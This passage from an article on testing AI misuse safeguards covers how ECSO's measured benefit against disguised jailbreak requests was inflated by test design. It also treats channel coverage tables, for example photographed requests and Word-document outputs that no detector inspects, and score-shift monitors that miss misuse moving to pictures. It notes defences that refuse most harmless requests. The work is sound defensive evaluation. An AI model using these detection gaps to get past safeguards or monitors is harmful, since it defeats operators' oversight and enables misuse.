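The largest exaggeration involved ECSO, a defence that asks the model whether its own answer is harmful. If the model answers yes, ECSO has it describe the attached picture and write a new answer using that description instead of the picture. ECSO does nothing without a picture, so each test request included an unrelated one. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and one type of disguise, ECSO appeared to reduce harmful answers from 68% to 5%. When ECSO received the disguised requests instead, the reduction was only 3 percentage points, which could easily be chance.

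The researchers had collected those two results at different times, and hosted models can change. When they later repeated both tests together, the benefit with disguised requests was 11 points, still not statistically significant. The original tests inflated the benefit by 18 to 60 points in six of seven combinations of model and disguise. The exception was Claude Sonnet 4.6, where ECSO did about equally well in both tests.

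Zhang and colleagues expected the inflation to come from the step in which the model judges its own answer, because that step decides whether ECSO writes a new one. They tested this on two open models by giving the plain request to one step at a time. Giving it to the judging step made no significant difference. With one of the two disguises, giving it only to the step that writes the new answer reduced harmful answers by 18 points on one model and 26 on the other. In effect, the test had replaced the attack with a plain request before the model wrote its final answer.

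Another defence, SemanticSmooth, showed no significant inflation. It rewords the request several times, collects the answers and takes a majority vote. Only the voting step received the plain request, after the model had written every answer. With one disguise, SemanticSmooth reduced harmful answers from 57% to about 2% whether it received the plain or the disguised request, but it did much worse with the other disguise.

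This mistake is easy to make because the reference code that the researchers started from fills every step of the defence from a single field, so someone who copied it faithfully would repeat the error without noticing. Zhang and colleagues also examined four other released test programs and a widely used benchmark. Some stored the plain and disguised requests side by side, which could lead to the same error, but the researchers found no other published result that the mistake had inflated.

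The same mistake could hide a coverage gap completely. Suppose a test program turns a request into a picture, keeps the original text in its records and passes that text to a text-only classifier. The classifier would block the request in the test, but in the real product it would never receive that text.

Zhang and colleagues' main comparison covers three kinds of defence, two small open models and two disguises, and they don't expect its exact inflation figures to apply to other systems. But they expect inflation to be larger when the plain request reaches a part of the defence that has more control over the outcome. That is plausible, but they tested the explanation step by step only in ECSO. The exact rates, like their other results, also depend on which language model judged the answers.

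### A coverage table

A coverage table lists the channels in rows and the detectors in columns. Suppose a university has an assistant that is allowed to explain a subject but not to write students' coursework. Students can type a request or photograph an assignment sheet. The assistant can write a reply, create a Word document or use a tool call to upload work to the course website. Its three detectors are a request classifier for typed requests, a reply classifier for written replies and an upload check for tool calls.

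The numbers in the table below are invented. The second column shows how many of 100 misuse attempts produce a usable essay when all the detectors are off. In the other columns, the first number is how many of 100 misuse attempts the detector blocks, and the second is how many of 100 legitimate attempts it blocks.

| Channel | Essays with detectors off | Request classifier | Reply classifier | Upload check |
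|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed request | 70 | 90 / 3 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Photographed request | 55 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Written reply | 70 | 0 / 0 | 85 / 4 | 0 / 0 |
| Word document | 65 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Upload to the course website | 40 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 95 / 1 |

To fill in a row, testers put matched pairs of material into one channel and keep the rest of the exchange the same. One request in a pair might ask for a finished essay on the French Revolution, and the other for help planning one. For channels that carry answers, a test program can replace the model and return prepared essays and study notes, so the results don't depend on whether the model refuses. The detectors should record their verdicts without blocking anything, because a block by one could prevent another from running. With all the detectors running, a hundred pairs fill the whole row at once.

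The operator has to test the real model to fill in the column for essays with detectors off. This column shows how much misuse a gap would allow today, and the operator should measure it again after every model upgrade.

A defence can get an excellent safety score by refusing nearly everything, so the number of legitimate requests it blocks matters too. In one set of tests by Zhang and colleagues, the defence with the best safety score on Google's Gemini models refused 74% to 100% of the matched harmless requests. WildGuard blocked far more of the harmless requests that are easily mistaken for harmful ones than of the ordinary ones, so the university should test both kinds and report the results separately.

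A hundred legitimate requests are also too few to measure a low false positive rate. A detector that wrongly blocks 0.1% of legitimate requests would have a 90% chance of blocking none of the hundred. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%, the testers would need about 3,000 legitimate requests without a false alarm.

### What a pair of zeros means

The entry "0 / 0" may mean that the detector did not receive the material, or that it received the material and scored everything below the threshold. To find out which, the operator can put a different harmless phrase in each test item and search the detector's input for those phrases. This test requires no harmful material, so the operator can repeat it after every software update.

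The search should cover the whole input. Zhang and colleagues checked 100 stored inputs from another part of their study and found that all were different but shared a long opening. Comparing only the opening words would have made them look identical.

A detector can also receive the material and fail to return a verdict. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, asked reasoning models, which generate hidden reasoning before they answer, to score prompts for safety. With a limit of 16 tokens, three of the models returned no valid score for any of 100 prompts because their hidden reasoning used up the limit. If the software turns an empty response into a default score, the detector appears to be working even though it hasn't scored the prompt. Leong recommends treating an empty response as a failure.

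The university's table lists both photographs and Word documents as coverage gaps. A student who uses only one of them still has to get past a detector, either on the request or on the response. But when a student photographs the assignment and receives the essay as a Word document, no detector inspects anything useful. The assistant accepts requests in two ways and returns results in three, so testers should try all six combinations.

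The table can't reveal a channel nobody has listed. The operator can check the list of tools the model can call as well as the product's documentation, and outside testers may find other channels. The university could also refuse to release a new feature until someone has filled in its row.

### Monitoring after release

People may use a system differently after its release, so an operator can also monitor whether the detectors' scores change. This is called shift detection. Leong's main method compares the latest 100 or 200 scores from a classifier with an earlier set that the operator has kept as a reference. It calculates

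*D* = max |*F*(recent) − *F*(reference)|

where *F* is the share of scores at or below a given value, and the maximum is over all possible values. If 90% of the reference scores were at or below 0.5 but only 70% of recent ones are, the difference at that value is 0.2. An alarm goes off when the largest difference exceeds a threshold.

Leong tested this in 800 runs, with four classifiers and five kinds of change. The monitor detected 86.8% of the changes, counting only runs in which a matching stream with no change raised no alarm. With a window of 100 scores, it responded after about 40 prompts on average.

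These results are encouraging for large, sudden changes, but most of the test streams switched from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones, and real traffic rarely changes that much. Leong acknowledges that the tests measured whether the monitor detected a change in the scores, not whether it detected a drop in the classifier's accuracy. On more varied traffic, like that of a real product, the monitor raised 5.4 times as many false alarms unless its threshold was reset using representative traffic.

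This kind of monitor would probably miss misuse that moves from text to pictures, because misuse is a small share of all requests. If ten requests in a million are misuse and all ten move, *D* changes by at most 0.00001. With two sets of 100 scores, chance alone produces a *D* of about 0.19 or more roughly one time in 20. The monitor might detect a change if thousands of people copied the same technique at once, or if a new feature led many ordinary users to send pictures with an empty text box.

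The operator would have a better chance of noticing the move if it looked only at accounts that a classifier had recently blocked. In the earlier example of 1,000 people misusing a system through text, 270 of the 900 people who were stopped tried another channel. If their accounts began sending pictures much more often than other accounts, the operator could notice the change even though no detector read the pictures. The log would need to record only that an account had sent a picture, which takes little storage and is less intrusive than keeping the picture. Innocent users might also try a picture after a false alarm, so an increase would be a reason to test the picture channel but would not prove misuse.

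None of this helps reveal a channel whose use doesn't change the logs. Leong's monitor receives the text that a classifier reads, along with the classifier's score and internal representation of that text. If using a channel changes none of these, *D* is the same no matter how many people use the channel. The earlier argument about identical reads therefore applies to the monitor too.

Records from outside the assistant can sometimes reveal such a channel. Suppose the course website records 500 uploads from the university's assistant in a week, but the assistant's log contains only 460. If both counts are accurate, the other 40 took a route that the assistant doesn't log. The operator can then look for that route, even if it isn't in the coverage table.

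### What official guidance asks for

Official guidance on testing safeguards is mostly voluntary and rarely discusses channels in this sense. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends that a developer state what its safeguards must prevent, list the safeguards, gather evidence that they work, plan to reassess them regularly, and decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient. The institute also recommends that third parties gather or review the evidence. The full paper, *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, comes with a template for following these steps.

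The institute's description of the five steps doesn't include testing each channel. A developer could list every safeguard it has and still overlook a channel that has none. But a developer that takes the first step literally could still end up testing each channel. If the safeguards "must prevent users" from carrying out cyber attacks with the model, tests of typed requests alone can't show that a product with picture uploads meets the requirement.

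The AI Security Institute notes in an example safety case (a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe) that evaluating all safeguards at once is often difficult in practice. Testing them separately is easier, but it makes a coverage table more important, because all three of the university's detectors could do well in their own tests even though none inspects Word documents.

In January 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a second draft of its guidelines for developers, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. The draft recommends red-teaming a realistic version of the product, which means having testers try to get around its safeguards. It suggests testing the model without safeguards, with safeguards, and as part of a complete system. The first of these tests would give an operator the undefended results that a coverage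 table needs.

The draft also recommends monitoring every "distribution channel" for misuse. NIST uses the term for the ways people get access to a model, such as through a cloud provider or by downloading it. This is not the monitoring a coverage table requires, because a company could monitor every distribution channel and still never inspect a picture. The draft mentions text, images and other kinds of input in its advice on measuring what a model can do, but it doesn't ask developers to test their safeguards on each of them.

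NIST addressed monitoring again in March 2026 in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026). According to NIST, the report draws on three workshops and a literature review to identify gaps, barriers and open questions. It is therefore more useful as a guide to unsolved problems than as a set of tests.

*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a paper from the research organisation GovAI, argues that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them between companies. It recommends that companies use shared benchmarks and report results for each category of biological risk, along with false positive rates on harmless prompts. Reporting these results by channel too would require more tests, but it would make it much harder for a high average score on text to hide a score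 of zero on images.
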